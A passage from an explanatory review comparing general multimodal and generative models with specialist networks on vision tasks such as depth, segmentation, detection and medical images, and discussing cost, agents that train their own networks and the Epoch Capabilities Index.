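Vision Banana and Depth Anything 3 each score higher on two datasets. Vision Banana has the higher average only because of DIODE, without which Depth Anything 3 would lead by about a point. On nuScenes, another set of driving scenes, Vision Banana scored 0.643, while the specialised UniK3D scored 0.840. However, Vision Banana works from the picture alone, whereas Depth Anything 3 also needs details of the camera, such as its focal length. It seems fairer to describe Vision Banana as level with the specialists than as ahead of them. A specialist also costs far less to run.

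The extra training did not noticeably harm Vision Banana's ability to generate images. Human judges preferred its output to Nano Banana Pro's 53.5% of the time for new images and 47.8% of the time for edits. This may not hold for other models. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) applied a public version of the training recipe to four models. They mostly kept their editing ability, but all four became worse at generating images from text.

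### SenseNova-Vision and GenCeption

Some answers, such as the words on a sign or the coordinates of 200 boxes, are awkward to draw. *Vision as Unified Multimodal Generation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SenseNova-Vision, which is built on Bagel, a model that generates both text and pictures. SenseNova-Vision writes boxes, body joints and camera positions as text, and draws masks, depths and surface directions. For some tasks it first writes a legend of regions and colours, then draws the mask that the legend describes.

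Its tuning was much heavier than "a small share of task data" suggests. The SenseTime team converted public vision datasets into instructions and answers, and the part that they generated or curated themselves has 50 million examples. The resulting model outperformed Vision Banana on several tests, though only some of the comparisons are fair:

| Test | SenseNova-Vision | Vision Banana | Difference in method |
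|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (mIoU) | 71.2 | 69.9 | Only Vision Banana avoided all benchmark training sets |
| ReasonSeg | 63.2 | 79.3 | Gemini interpreted the descriptions for Vision Banana |
| KITTI depth (δ1) | 95.9% | 91.5% | SenseNova-Vision's depths are rescaled to fit; Vision Banana's are in metres |
| NYU surface directions (average error) | 14.4° | 17.8° | Same caution about training sets |

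The depth scores are not comparable because one is for relative depth and the other for metric depth. Specialists kept their lead on some tasks. In panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and separates individual objects, SenseNova-Vision scored 48.8, while the best specialist scored 55.9.

GenCeption, introduced in *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), applies the idea to video. It adapts WAN 2.1, a public video generator that normally starts from noise and cleans it up in 50 steps. GenCeption is faster because it takes the real video as input, with the noise level set to zero, and runs the network once. A text prompt selects the output, such as depth or surface directions. Most of the tuning data consisted of 7,500 computer-rendered videos of people.

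They also tuned other pretrained networks on the same 7,500 videos and compared how well each estimated relative depth on three benchmarks:

| Pretrained network | Weights | AbsRel (lower is better) | δ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 0.6 billion | 0.281 | 52.2% |
| VideoMAE V2 | 1 billion | 0.154 | 66.9% |
| WAN 2.1, small | 1.3 billion | 0.122 | 85.8% |
| WAN 2.1, large | 14 billion | 0.093 | 90.7% |

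V-JEPA and VideoMAE V2 learned by filling in hidden parts of videos. The small WAN is only slightly larger than VideoMAE V2, so size probably does not explain its lead. Wang and colleagues credit WAN's training to generate video, but the networks also learned from different videos, and only WAN was trained with captions.

With three more synthetic datasets, the large GenCeption reached an AbsRel of 0.071. Depth Anything 3 scored 0.096, and the best specialist, VGGT-Ω, scored 0.067 after training on about 600 million frames, compared with GenCeption's 1.2 million. (The last figure leaves out everything WAN saw before tuning.)

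These depth scores come from a version tuned for depth alone. Training one network on several tasks together raised AbsRel on the animated film *Sintel* from 0.130 to 0.156. Adding 3D body joints to the mixture made performance much worse, so the combined model leaves them out. GenCeption's lead in outlining objects from descriptions also needs a caveat, because the paper says that the model used no training sets from its test benchmarks but lists one of those benchmarks, MeViS, among the training data for this task.

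### Examples in the prompt instead of tuning

Some colour codes are easier to show with examples than to explain in words. In *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) put solved examples in the prompts of two commercial video generators, Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, without changing their weights.

The researchers invented a colour scramble to rule out tasks that the models had seen before. The new red value is 255 minus the old blue, green stays the same, and the new blue is the old red plus 128, starting again from zero after 255. A pixel of (200, 100, 50) becomes (205, 100, 72). When the prompt stated this rule only in words, Omni's pictures were about as far from the right answer as the unedited originals. One example reduced the error in 31 of the 32 prompt layouts, and further examples usually reduced it more.

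An example that showed only the finished picture, without the original, helped nearly as much as one that showed both. A finished picture alone can't reveal the rule, so the first example probably helped the model recognise what kind of result the words described. Later examples may have taught it something about the rule, but the researchers caution that they can't separate the two effects using their curves.

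Omni's average error in predicting surface directions on scenes from *Sintel* was 72.4° with no examples. Much of that error came from using the wrong colours for each direction, and rotating all its answers to best fit the truth reduced it to 55.3°. With the same correction, the error was 47.0° with one example and 46.1° with five. Specialised networks have errors of roughly 13° to 25° on other benchmarks. In another test, Omni misplaced or missed about half of the body joints, while specialists miss fewer than a tenth.

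On mazes and physics puzzles, errors sometimes rose again after two or three examples, as the models blended scenes from different examples.

### Already present, or supplied by tuning?

Gabeur and colleagues conclude that Nano Banana Pro could already interpret images and that tuning only brought out this ability. Their results are compatible with that, but the paper gives no scores for the untuned model on the same tests. Even if the tuning data made up a very small share of a huge training run, they could still include many examples. Other models also labelled the segmentation data, so tuning may have passed on those models' abilities.

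Untuned models have had mixed results. *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners* (2026) tested three public image editors without further tuning. On surface directions in NYU's indoor photographs, the best had an average error of 17.7°, almost the same as Vision Banana's 17.8°. On Cityscapes, the best editor scored only 25.7, far below Vision Banana's 69.9. Merging the 19 classes into seven broader ones raised the editor's score to 49.5, so keeping many classes and colours apart was part of the difficulty. Vision Banana was tuned from Nano Banana Pro, a different model from the editors, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap tuning would close.

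An untuned model's original training data may also have included depth maps or masks. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) therefore uses "zero-shot" to mean only that nobody tuned the model for the task, and it tests segmentation on manga and paintings, for which masks are rare in any training set.

GenCeption provides the strongest evidence that much of the ability comes from pretraining. The network learned almost nothing when it had the same design and tuning data but started from random weights, and it did better the more pretrained layers it kept. Versions tuned only on rendered people also produced good results for real animals and robots, whose shapes they could not have learned from the tuning videos. SenseNova-Vision's training also suggests that much of the ability in geometry comes from pretraining, because the model was fastest to learn depth and surface directions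 and slowest to learn to find many small objects in a crowded scene.

But tuning seems to teach more than a colour code. On *Sintel*, GenCeption's estimates of surface direction were off by 29.3° on average, while Omni's were off by 46° even after it was given five examples and its colour convention was corrected. Omni is a different model, so this comparison is rough too. Most plausibly, generators learn a great deal about shape and distance from making pictures, and tuning makes this knowledge precise as well as readable. For naming and separating objects, the tuning data probably contributes more. As with LLaVA on ImageNet, forecasters should not take an untuned score as a model's limit.

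### What these systems owe to language

All of these systems take text instructions, and their base models learned from images or videos paired with text. Several also used a separate language model. Veo 3's public interface uses one to rewrite each prompt, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model, not the video generator, probably solved their Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes, symmetry patterns and robot routes from the image alone, so the video generator must have contributed to solving those.

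Language helps most when the description is the hard part of the task. Wang and colleagues tested how well models outline objects in video from a description. On one benchmark, SAM 3 scored 41.3 by itself and 64.5 when Gemini 3.5 Flash interpreted the descriptions. GenCeption scored 75.8 without a model like Gemini, though it still relied on WAN's text encoder and on training with real videos and descriptions.

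Estimating depth appears to depend less on language. VideoMAE V2 learned from video without text, yet after tuning it placed two-thirds of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the right relative distance. WAN, which was trained with captions, did better, but the two models also differ in other ways. Isolating the effect of captions would require training two generators on the same videos, one with captions and one without, and then tuning them identically. Hochlehnert and colleagues also leave open whether a model trained on video alone would learn from examples in its prompt.

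## Detection, segmentation, geometry and expert images: from July 2025 to September 2026

In mid-2025, most leading multimodal language models could answer only in text, which is poorly suited to giving an outline or a map of distances. In July 2025, Ramachandran and colleagues at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology (EPFL) published scores for seven of them on standard computer vision tests. In September 2026, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues tested six newer models on a much wider range of tasks in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*.

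### Boxes and depth maps from small questions

When the EPFL team asked GPT-4o for the coordinates of bounding boxes, it reached an AP50 of only 17.7 on COCO. It was much better at recognising what all or part of a picture showed. The team therefore used prompt chaining, in which a program splits a visual task into many small questions that a model can answer in words, then assembles the answers.

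For detection, the model first lists the objects in the picture. Suppose one of them is a sheep. The program divides the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and prompts the model to check whether each cell contains any part of the sheep. It cuts away the parts without sheep, lays a new grid over what is left and repeats. It uses a coarse grid to crop the picture quickly and a finer one to trim the edges.

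The last grid limits how exact the box can be. If the box is 30 pixels too wide and 30 too tall, it still passes the 75% IoU threshold for a sheep of 210 by 210 pixels (210² / 240², or 0.77). For a sheep of 100 by 100 pixels, it passes the 50% threshold but not the 75% one (100² / 130², or 0.59).

For segmentation, an ordinary algorithm first groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches called superpixels. The model then classifies each patch from three views: a close crop, the patch with some of its surroundings, and the whole picture. On a sample of 100 pictures, leaving out the middle view lowered GPT-4o's mIoU from about 42 to 31.

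Depth takes more arithmetic, because the model only compares pairs of superpixels and picks the one that is farther away. The program then looks for a value *x* for each superpixel that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum (x_i - x_j - 1)^2$$

The sum covers every pair in which the model judged *i* to be farther away than *j*. Another term keeps neighbouring superpixels similar. Suppose the model judges a wall to be farther away than a table, and both to be farther away than a cup. With the average set to zero, the best values are 0.67 for the wall, 0 for the table and −0.67 for the cup. The program then stretches and shifts these values to fit the true distances. If the true distances are 4, 2 and 1 metres, the fitted ones are 3.8, 2.3 and 0.8. All three are within a factor of 1.25, so δ1 would be perfect, although the model never estimated a distance. These scores measure relative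 depth and are fairly lenient.

Surface directions work in the same way, with separate comparisons for how far each superpixel faces right, up and forward.

### The same chain with specialists and with perfect answers

A low score from a prompt chain could mean that the model is poor at the visual task or that the chain is crude. To separate the two, Ramachandran and colleagues ran other sources of answers through the same chain. The first control uses answers from a specialised network. For detection, this is DETR, and the program keeps each grid cell that overlaps the box DETR predicted. The second control uses the dataset's true labels, so every answer is correct.

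| Task and score | GPT-4o, chain | Specialist, chain | Specialist alone | Perfect answers, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (ImageNet top-1) | 77.2 (no chain) | – | 90.9 (Model Soups) | – |
| Detection (AP50) | 60.6 | 72.3 | 73.3 (DETR) | 92.2 |
| Detection (AP75) | 32.0 | 38.4 | 63.6 (DETR) | 49.3 |
| Segmentation (mIoU) | 44.9 | 60.6 | 65.5 (OneFormer) | 83.4 |
| Outlining the object at a marked point (mIoU) | 59.1 | 72.3 | 80.1 (SAM) | 81.8 |
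| Relative depth (δ1) | 0.461 | 0.568 | 0.768 (Omnidata) | 0.571 |

At AP50, the chain lowers DETR's score by one point, so nearly all of GPT-4o's deficit is due to GPT-4o itself. At the stricter AP75, even perfect answers in the chain score only 49.3. GPT-4o is 32 points behind DETR run alone at this setting but only 6 behind DETR run through the chain, so most of the apparent gap comes from the chain.

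The team also combined GPT-4o's list of objects with perfect answers about the grid cells, which gave an AP50 of 75.4. About 17 of the 32 points between GPT-4o's score and the score for perfect answers in this chain therefore come from listing the wrong objects or missing some, and about 15 come from locating objects badly.

Co-DETR, a later and stronger detector than DETR, scored 90.1 in the chain. However, GPT-4o beat 4M-21, a vision network the team used as a zero-shot reference, by 60.6 to 55.5 in the same chain. The pictures were easier than usual because the team kept only those with a single example of each class.

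The chain lowered some models' scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached an AP50 of 55.1 when it wrote coordinates directly but 39.8 with the chain, and Qwen2-VL fell from 44.1 to 35.6. The main comparison therefore understates what both models can do. The chain raised GPT-4o's score by 43 points, so a single score can be a poor measure of what a model can see.

On classification, which needed no chain, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.8%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 73.9%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.9%, o4-mini 55.9%, Qwen2-VL 55.5% and Llama 3.2 49.2%. o4-mini's score is probably too low, because the team sent 100 pictures per request and this model did much better with fewer.

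**Weaker geometry.** On depth, a model given only a blank picture scored 0.375, so the gaps between the scores matter more than their size suggests. GPT-4o covered a little under half the distance from that baseline to Omnidata's score in the chain. In detection, where a blank picture scores almost nothing, it reached 84% of DETR's score. GPT-4o picked the farther superpixel correctly 71% of the time, compared with 94% for Omnidata and 54% for the blank picture. When it ranked patches by how far their surfaces faced right, its ranking had a correlation of −0.14 with the truth, so it tended to confuse left and right.

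Models that reason at length before answering did better at geometry. On the full set of 100 pictures, o4-mini picked the farther superpixel 74% of the time, and its left-right correlation was 0.22. OpenAI's o3 seemed to improve much more, but the team tested it only on the ten pictures where GPT-4o had done worst, and almost any other model would have done better than GPT-4o on those.

A finer chain would remove much of the method's own error. With 2,000 superpixels and 64,000 comparisons per picture, perfect answers reproduced the true order of distances almost exactly (a rank correlation of 0.98, against 0.83 in the main test). GPT-4o gained little from finer chains, because its wrong answers soon limited accuracy. So many comparisons would also be very expensive. Estimating depth cost about $0.57 per picture with 200 comparisons, so 64,000 at the same rate would cost more than $180.

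Having the model draw its answer was not yet a reliable alternative. When asked to colour in the object at a marked point, GPT-4o's image generator scored 28.1, less than half of GPT-4o's score in the chain, partly because it shifted or invented objects.

### Six general models in September 2026

Rasheed and colleagues tested four American models (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3) and two Chinese ones (Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K3). They grouped their 55 benchmarks into 34 capabilities, from reading text to navigating a simulated room. The models wrote out polygons, the corners of boxes or depth values, and a program turned these into masks or maps, so the researchers did not need to ask yes-or-no questions about grid cells. In some runs the model wrote code that produced the depth map, or used tools that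 produced the masks, so the scores do not always measure how well a model sees without such help.

For each capability, the study compares the models with a reference system, people, or both. GPT-6 Astra had the best score of the six models in every row below. Lower scores are better for depth and reconstruction.

| Capability and score | GPT-6 Astra | Next best of the six | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
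| Object detection (F1) | 89.1 | 87.0 | 78.4 (Rex-Omni) |
| Segmentation (average IoU) | 81.3 | 70.9 | 77.0 (SAM 3 Agent) |
| 3D object detection (AP) | 17.3 | 13.8 | 16.8 (WildDet3D) |
| Video segmentation (J&F) | 84.5 | 57.9 | 91.0 (BEE) |
| Body joints (AP) | 75.2 | 52.5 | 83.6 (ViTPose++) |
| Depth (AbsRel) | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.44 (Depth Anything 3) |
| 3D reconstruction from several views (error) | 1.40 | 1.72 | 0.61 (VGGT) |
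| Image restoration (PSNR) | 17.7 | 17.5 | 30.7 (MIRAGE) |

F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), and a match here requires an overlap of at least 50%. J&F is the average of mask overlap and edge accuracy over the frames of a video.

In detection, GPT-6 Astra and Qwen 3.8-Max both beat the reference by more than 8 points. Only GPT-6 Astra beats it in segmentation and 3D object detection, and its margin in 3D is half a point. Fable 5 is second of the six in segmentation but last in detection, with 31.1.

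The paper's text and its main table are sometimes inconsistent. The text gives the deficit in video segmentation as 7.9 points, but the scores in the table differ by 6.5. According to the text, more reasoning is also not enough to close the gap in segmentation, but GPT-6 Astra is 4.3 points ahead in the table. The table's figures seem safer to use because it lists each model's score.

Restoration has the most striking deficit among these tasks. It means removing noise, blur, rain or darkness from a photograph, and the score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

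$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MSE is the average squared difference between the restored pixels and the true ones. A PSNR of 30.7 corresponds to a typical error of about 7 on the scale from 0 to 255, and a PSNR of 17.7 to an error of about 33. The study sorts capabilities into tiers by the ratio of the scores, which is 58% for restoration. This ratio understates the gap because decibels are logarithmic. The average squared error is about 20 times as large at 17.7 as at 30.7.

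GPT-6 Astra restored pictures by instructing an image generator. In a dark photograph of a bowling alley, it turned four pins into five, put pins on an empty lane and altered the text on a banner. The result looked plausible, so similar errors in a medical scan could be hard to notice.

Rasheed and colleagues conclude that general models do best on tasks that depend on meaning, reasoning or whole objects, and worst on tasks that demand exact measurement, faithful reproduction, consistency between frames or rare expert knowledge. Most of the table fits this. 3D object detection fits less well, because it requires estimating distance and size, yet GPT-6 Astra is level with the dedicated network. Both scores are low, though, so both systems may simply be weak at this task.

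### What the references are

Whether general models have reached "specialist level" depends on the reference they are compared with. Rasheed and colleagues define a reference as either a dedicated specialist or an earlier general-purpose model with the strongest reported result, but their discussion often calls both kinds specialists. For example, all six models beat "the specialist" at finding the object a phrase describes in a 3D scene, but this reference is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model. On the same test, people score 95.0 and GPT-6 Astra scores 73.8.

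The references for detection and segmentation are also more general than single-task networks. Rex-Omni, from *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025), also points at objects, finds them from descriptions, analyses page layouts and reads text. SAM 3 Agent is a multimodal language model that uses the segmentation network SAM 3 as a tool, so GPT-6 Astra's 4.3-point lead is over a general model working with a specialist. The reference score of 77.0 is probably from ReasonSeg, where SAM 3 with Gemini also scored 77.0 and Vision Banana scored 79.3. ReasonSeg's descriptions need reasoning, so a segmentation network without a language model could hardly compete.

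Eight of the references are networks built for a narrow visual task and contain no general language model. The table above includes six of them, which handle 3D detection, video segmentation, body joints, depth, reconstruction and restoration. The other two analyse tissue slides and satellite pictures. GPT-6 Astra beats one of the eight, WildDet3D, by half a point and loses to the other seven.

That count is a little unfair to the general models. If a general model already held the best published result on a benchmark, it had presumably outscored any specialised models tested there, so a new model that beats it also beats them. Some of the specialised models had probably also trained on images from the same dataset as the test. Even so, there is little evidence that a 2026 general model outperforms the best specialised model at the task the specialised model was built for.

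### Medical and satellite pictures

The results for expert images vary even more:

| Task and score | Best of the six | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions (accuracy) | 86.0 (GPT-6 Astra) | 81.5 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Locating structures in 3D scans (mIoU) | 73.9 (GPT-6 Astra) | 59.4 (M3D-LaMed) |
| Locating findings in 2D medical images (AP50) | 61.5 (GPT-6 Astra) | 81.8 (RadVLM) |
| Finding and naming cell nuclei and tissue (macro-F1) | 23.8 (GPT-6 Astra) | 57.1 (HoVer-NeXt) |
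| Questions about satellite pictures (accuracy) | 50.0 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 43.9 (GPT-5.4) |
| Outlining described objects in satellite pictures (mIoU) | 26.4 (GPT-6 Astra) | 75.5 (RSRefSeg 2) |

In both fields, general models answer questions about a picture better than they locate things in it. In the study, people score 45.5% on the medical questions, about half of GPT-6 Astra's score. On tissue slides, people score 82.0, more than three times as high as any of the six models. The medical questions probably test medical knowledge more than sight, since GPT-5.1 had correctly answered 43.9% of the questions in MedXpertQA-MM, one of the study's benchmarks, without seeing the pictures.

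On the slides, the models could often find and outline a nucleus but could not identify what type of cell it belonged to. These errors lower macro-F1 sharply because it averages the score over cell types, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. A similar pattern appeared with aircraft types, which a model's visual features separated better than its answers did. No one has yet shown that the cause is the same for cell types, but if it is, adding labelled slides to the training data would help more than using a better language model.

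GPT-6 Astra's 14.5-point lead on 3D scans is over a reference model, M3D-LaMed, built on Llama 2, a 2023 language model with 7 billion weights. The reference was not nnU-Net, the usual choice for outlining organs in such scans. The result is still impressive, since the next best of the six models scored only 46.0. On 2D medical images, where the reference is a newer model tuned for radiology, GPT-6 Astra is 20 points behind.

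### No growth rate from these two studies

GPT-4o's detection score of 60.6 in July 2025 and GPT-6 Astra's 89.1 in September 2026 are not directly comparable, so the 28-point difference does not measure how much general models improved over those 14 months. GPT-4o's score is an AP50 on COCO pictures with one object per class, obtained through a chain of questions. GPT-6 Astra's is an F1 score on other pictures, with boxes that the model wrote down directly. Unlike F1, AP also depends on how well a system ranks its boxes by confidence.

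The two studies' depth scores aren't directly comparable, because the first study fitted each depth map to the true distances before scoring it and the two used different scenes. Comparing them leads to the opposite mistake of seeing no improvement, since GPT-4o's AbsRel was 0.618 in the first study and GPT-6 Astra's was 0.63 in the second. Even Depth Anything 3, a fixed network, has an AbsRel of 0.44 in the second study, against 0.096 in the tests of the video model GenCeption.

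Measuring improvement between two models requires running both on the same test. Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision tools, ran two models on one version of its detection benchmark, with little reasoning allowed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, scored 33.7% and GPT-6 Astra scored 82.1%. This is good evidence of a large improvement between these two models, but they come from different developers, and two scores give little evidence about the shape of the trend. Roboflow has since changed the benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.0% on the new version with the same setting. A forecaster who mixed the two versions would wrongly record a 17-point decline for the same model.

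### Cost, speed and specialists as tools

A general model that is accurate enough may still be too slow or too expensive. In the EPFL study, GPT-4o's detection chain cost $185.80 for about 1,700 pictures, or 11 cents each. Segmentation cost 46 cents a picture, and estimating surface directions cost $1.30. Ramachandran and colleagues designed the chains for measurement, not everyday use, and a cheaper model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, completed the whole evaluation for about $50.

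Newer models don't need the chains, but they often reason at length. In late November 2026, Roboflow (2026) measured GPT-6 Astra on detection at two settings. (The page does not label the second, which appears to be high effort.)

| Setting | Overall score | Precision | Recall | Cost per picture | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 65.0% | 80.5% | 71.8% | $0.093 | 26 seconds |
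| Apparently high effort | 70.3% | 78.3% | 78.7% | $0.651 | 300 seconds |

The model found more of the objects for seven times the money and more than eleven times the wait, but it also drew a larger share of wrong boxes. If a farm wanted to count its sheep in one frame per second of video, an hour of footage would give it 3,600 pictures. Processing them one after another at low effort would cost about $335 and take 26 hours. Dedicated detectors can keep up with live video on a single graphics card, so they remain the obvious choice for a fixed and frequent task. The general model is probably cheaper for a few dozen pictures of something no detector covers, since nobody has to collect labels.

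Rasheed and colleagues also found that more reasoning multiplied GPT-6 Astra's cost by up to 13.22, sometimes for a small gain. The extra reasoning helped most where the model had an ability but used it inconsistently, as in estimating the position and size of a 3D box after recognising the object. It added little on tasks the model already did well. Tools were much cheaper, at 1.04 to 1.20 times the original cost in tests of reading and counting. In counting, the model first marks each object and then counts the marks.

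A language model can also use a specialised network as a tool. In SAM 3 Agent, described in *SAM 3* (2025), a multimodal language model interprets a request and gives SAM 3 a short phrase, such as "pixel character". SAM 3 returns candidate masks with exact edges, and the language model uses them to work out its final answer. The combination can reject a request that matches nothing in the picture, and it can outline particular aircraft types and dishes, which is difficult for SAM 3 alone.

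Rasheed and colleagues report similar gains when a general model uses a depth network to compare distances, a segmentation network to count objects, or a localisation network to find small targets in satellite pictures. They give no scores for these gains, so it is unclear how much of the 49-point deficit on satellite pictures disappears. They also leave open how a general model should decide when to call a specialist and how it should check the result.

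These combinations complicate any comparison between the two kinds of system. A user who gets a correct mask from a chat window may not know or care whether the language model drew it, so the combined system is the relevant one for predicting what people will be able to do with AI. But its results are misleading as evidence of whether ability has transferred from text to vision, because the tool had its own visual training.

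### Agents that train their own specialists

If no suitable specialist exists, a general model can try to build one. AI agents that write and run code can design a network, train it on labelled pictures and correct their own mistakes. In *1GC-7RC*, Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026) gave seven coding agents one graphics card and a strict time limit. In one task, the agents had 120 minutes to train a classifier from scratch on 100,000 small pictures in 200 classes. In another, they had 80 minutes to build a segmentation network for everyday photographs and could start from either of two trained backbones. Each agent made five attempts at each task.

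| Agent's model | Classification accuracy | Segmentation (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Script supplied at the start | 34.3% | 66.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.0% | 80.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.1% | 83.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.4% | 78.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 80.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.2% | 60.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.3% | 73.0 |
| Qwen 3.6+ | 56.1% | 62.6 |

All seven agents greatly improved on the classification script, whose model had trained only briefly. The best four also beat the 62.7% scored by a human-designed network from 2019, though under different conditions. In segmentation, two agents did worse on average than the script they started with. The agents could check their work on the same images used for the final score, so tuning to the test may have somewhat inflated these figures.

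Sonnet 4.6 won the segmentation task by having its network average its predictions for the original picture and for mirrored copies. Opus 4.7 launched the fewest training scripts and had the highest overall score across the benchmark's seven tasks, while Qwen launched the most and had the lowest. Kampa and colleagues found that many of Qwen's scripts tested small variations of one design. Outright failures were rare and mostly came from saving a network in a form that the scoring program could not load.

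Half a year later, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task*. They gave four agents, running on Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, labelled medical images and an ordinary processor. In the main condition, the agents had eight hours and no graphics card, trained weights or human help. They were compared with nnU-Net, a standard framework that configures and trains a segmentation network for each new dataset, which ran on a graphics card.

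The score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Two 10,000-pixel boxes that share 7,200 pixels have a Dice of 14,400 / 20,000, or 0.72, and an IoU of 0.56.

| Tasks | nnU-Net | Agents, median run | Agents, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with 2D pictures | 0.605 | 0.574 | 0.602 |
| Four with 3D scans | 0.779 | 0.637 | 0.664 |

The paper's headline figure, that agents reach 99% of nnU-Net's score in 2D, uses the best run for each task, apparently picked by its test score. The median run reached 95%, which is closer to what a hospital could expect from one attempt. The averages also include tasks on which both systems do poorly. On one set of heart X-rays with narrowed arteries, the best agent scored 0.152 and nnU-Net 0.090. In 3D the agents fell well short, and older methods without neural networks scored slightly higher (0.685) than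 the networks the agents trained, probably because 3D networks need more computing power than the processor could provide.

Memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation. Eight of the 13 tasks use datasets that appeared after the models' training cutoff. On the 2D tasks in that group, the median run did slightly better relative to nnU-Net than on tasks with older datasets.

To do this, an agent needs labelled pictures and must know how to write training code, which a language model can largely learn from text. A model that is good with text can therefore build a working vision system even when its own vision is weak, and no test of its answers about pictures would reveal this ability. Neither team tested how much the agents' own vision contributed, so this remains an inference from how the agents worked.

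The agents' visual ability did limit them when they tried to correct individual results. Cao and colleagues let each agent look at its program's outlines drawn over new test images and revise them. This fixed some gross errors, and the average Dice on the worst tenth of cases rose from 0.173 to 0.264. But the agents rated 91% of their revisions as improvements when only 50% were, and more rounds of revision hardly helped.

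In a matched comparison, agents that worked by eye reached an average Dice of 0.689. When they were given the true Dice after each revision, they reached 0.790, ahead of nnU-Net's 0.765 on the same images. The true score isn't available for a new patient, so 0.790 shows what better checking could achieve. The agents also trained their own networks to estimate the score. These networks could separate easy cases from hard ones but were poor at ranking two versions of the same outline, and they gave almost no benefit.

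A session with one of the Claude models cost only about $2.70, as much as using GPT-6 Astra to detect objects in 29 pictures at Roboflow's low setting. The tasks differ, and the $2.70 leaves out the labels, which are usually the expensive part for medical pictures. The finished program runs without the language model, at almost no cost per picture. But like older specialist programs, it can't outline a new structure until a doctor supplies labelled examples and has an agent train it again.

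## Whether one measure of general capability predicts visual ability

The visual studies of July 2025 and September 2026 can't show how fast general models improved, because they used different tests. Forecasters have the same problem with text. A benchmark distinguishes between models only while their scores are in the middle of the range. A model that is poor at mathematics and one that is much worse both score 0% on the hardest mathematics benchmark, and two very good models both score close to 100% on an easy one. Most benchmarks become too easy within months or a few years, and developers then switch to newer ones.

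*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale that combines many benchmarks and gives each model a single number for its capability. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores a complete table would hold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If this number also predicted scores on visual tests, a forecaster could use the long record of text benchmarks to predict visual abilities that have a much shorter record.

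### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* comes from educational testing, where it makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

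The next table gives an example with two invented tests, a photo quiz (difficulty 140, slope 0.1) and a set of spatial puzzles (difficulty 160, slope 0.2). For a model at 150, the exponent for the photo quiz is −0.1 × (150 − 140) = −1, which gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%.

| Model's capability | Photo quiz | Spatial puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 140 | 50% | 2% |
| 150 | 73% | 12% |
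| 160 | 88% | 50% |

Suppose one model took only the photo quiz and scored 73%, while another took only the puzzles and scored 50%. The formula places the first at 150 and the second at 160, so the second ranks higher even though they took different tests. This works only if other models took both tests, because those models' scores fix the tests' difficulties and slopes relative to each other.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores, not release dates or computing power. It sets the arbitrary units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Slopes differ a good deal between real benchmarks. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles with the same difficulty.

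The formula can also be used to check whether general capability predicts a visual score. If a model at 150 scored only 50% on the photo quiz instead of the predicted 73%, it would be worse with photographs than its general capability suggests. Ho and colleagues compared predicted and actual scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variation on average, though the formula had been fitted to those same scores. One of the exceptions was GeoBench, a visual benchmark that tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken. Gemini models did better on it than predicted, and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Google works more on multimodal tasks and Anthropic more on code.

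### Two visual benchmarks out of 59

The index now covers 264 models and the 59 benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Only two of them, GeoBench and VPCT, depend mainly on sight. In VPCT, a model looks at a drawing of a ball above some ramps and predicts which bucket the ball will fall into. In two more, OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, a model operates a computer, usually by looking at the screen. A few others, such as Humanity's Last Exam, include some questions with pictures. VideoMME, a set of questions about videos, was part of Epoch AI's data in 2025 but is not on the current list.

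None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can draw a box around an object, trace its outline or map distances. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but not for vision. A specialised network such as Depth Anything 3 can't have an index value, because a model needs scores on at least four of the benchmarks to get one.

So the ECI mostly measures ability with text and code. It may still predict visual ability, but only if models that are better with text and code also tend to be better at visual tasks.

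### Correlations and principal components

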